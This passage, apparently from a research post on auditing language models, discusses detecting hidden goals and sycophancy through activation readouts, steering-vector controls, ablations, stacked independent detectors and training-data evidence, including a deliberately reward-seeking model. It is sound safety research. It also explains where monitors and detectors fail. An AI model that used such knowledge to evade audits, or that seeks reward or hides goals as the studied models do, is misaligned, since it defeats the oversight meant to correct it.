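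The auditor should also run good text-only methods on the transcripts, including both a prompted judge and something like Amram's method. If these do as well as the method that reads activations, the detection may still be correct, but the activations have added nothing to it. The comparison is most informative when the text is the same and only the model's situation differs.

#### Interventions with proper controls

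To test whether the concept drives behaviour, the auditor has to change the concept and see whether the behaviour changes. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* why the usual control for this test is too easy. They averaged the differences between activations for 128 pairs of examples to get a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They then scaled every direction they tested so that each disturbed the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

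The real direction had a larger average effect than all 320 random directions. This proves little, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the real one. For a harder comparison, the researchers swapped the two examples in randomly chosen pairs before averaging, which keeps the same examples but scrambles the concept. Four of 320 directions made this way had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

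The scrambling still left about a quarter of these directions pointing largely the same way as the real one (cosine above 0.5, where 1 means identical). The four that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.8, and they may have worked because they still contained most of the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely each control direction resembles the real one, so readers can judge what the comparison rules out.

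An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so removing one may not change the behaviour even if the model normally uses that pathway.

#### Evidence from outside the activations

Suppose a detector that catches 80 per cent of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the others has flagged 476 transcripts, of which 80 are bad. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would flag 64 of the bad ones again and only about 16 of the others. About 80 per cent of the transcripts flagged twice would be bad, compared with 17 per cent after the first check.

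A second readout of the same activations is unlikely to be very independent of the first. Nanda expects the J-lens and NLAs to agree, partly because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, the directions the model uses to represent its vocabulary. They may therefore make the same mistakes.

Training data is a better source of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found faulty training examples behind the Russian replies, and those examples were there whether or not the NLA had described the activations correctly. An auditor without access to the data can test whether the model behaves in new situations as it would if it had the suspected goal. The researchers who trained the reward-seeking model did this with the biases they had left out of its later training.
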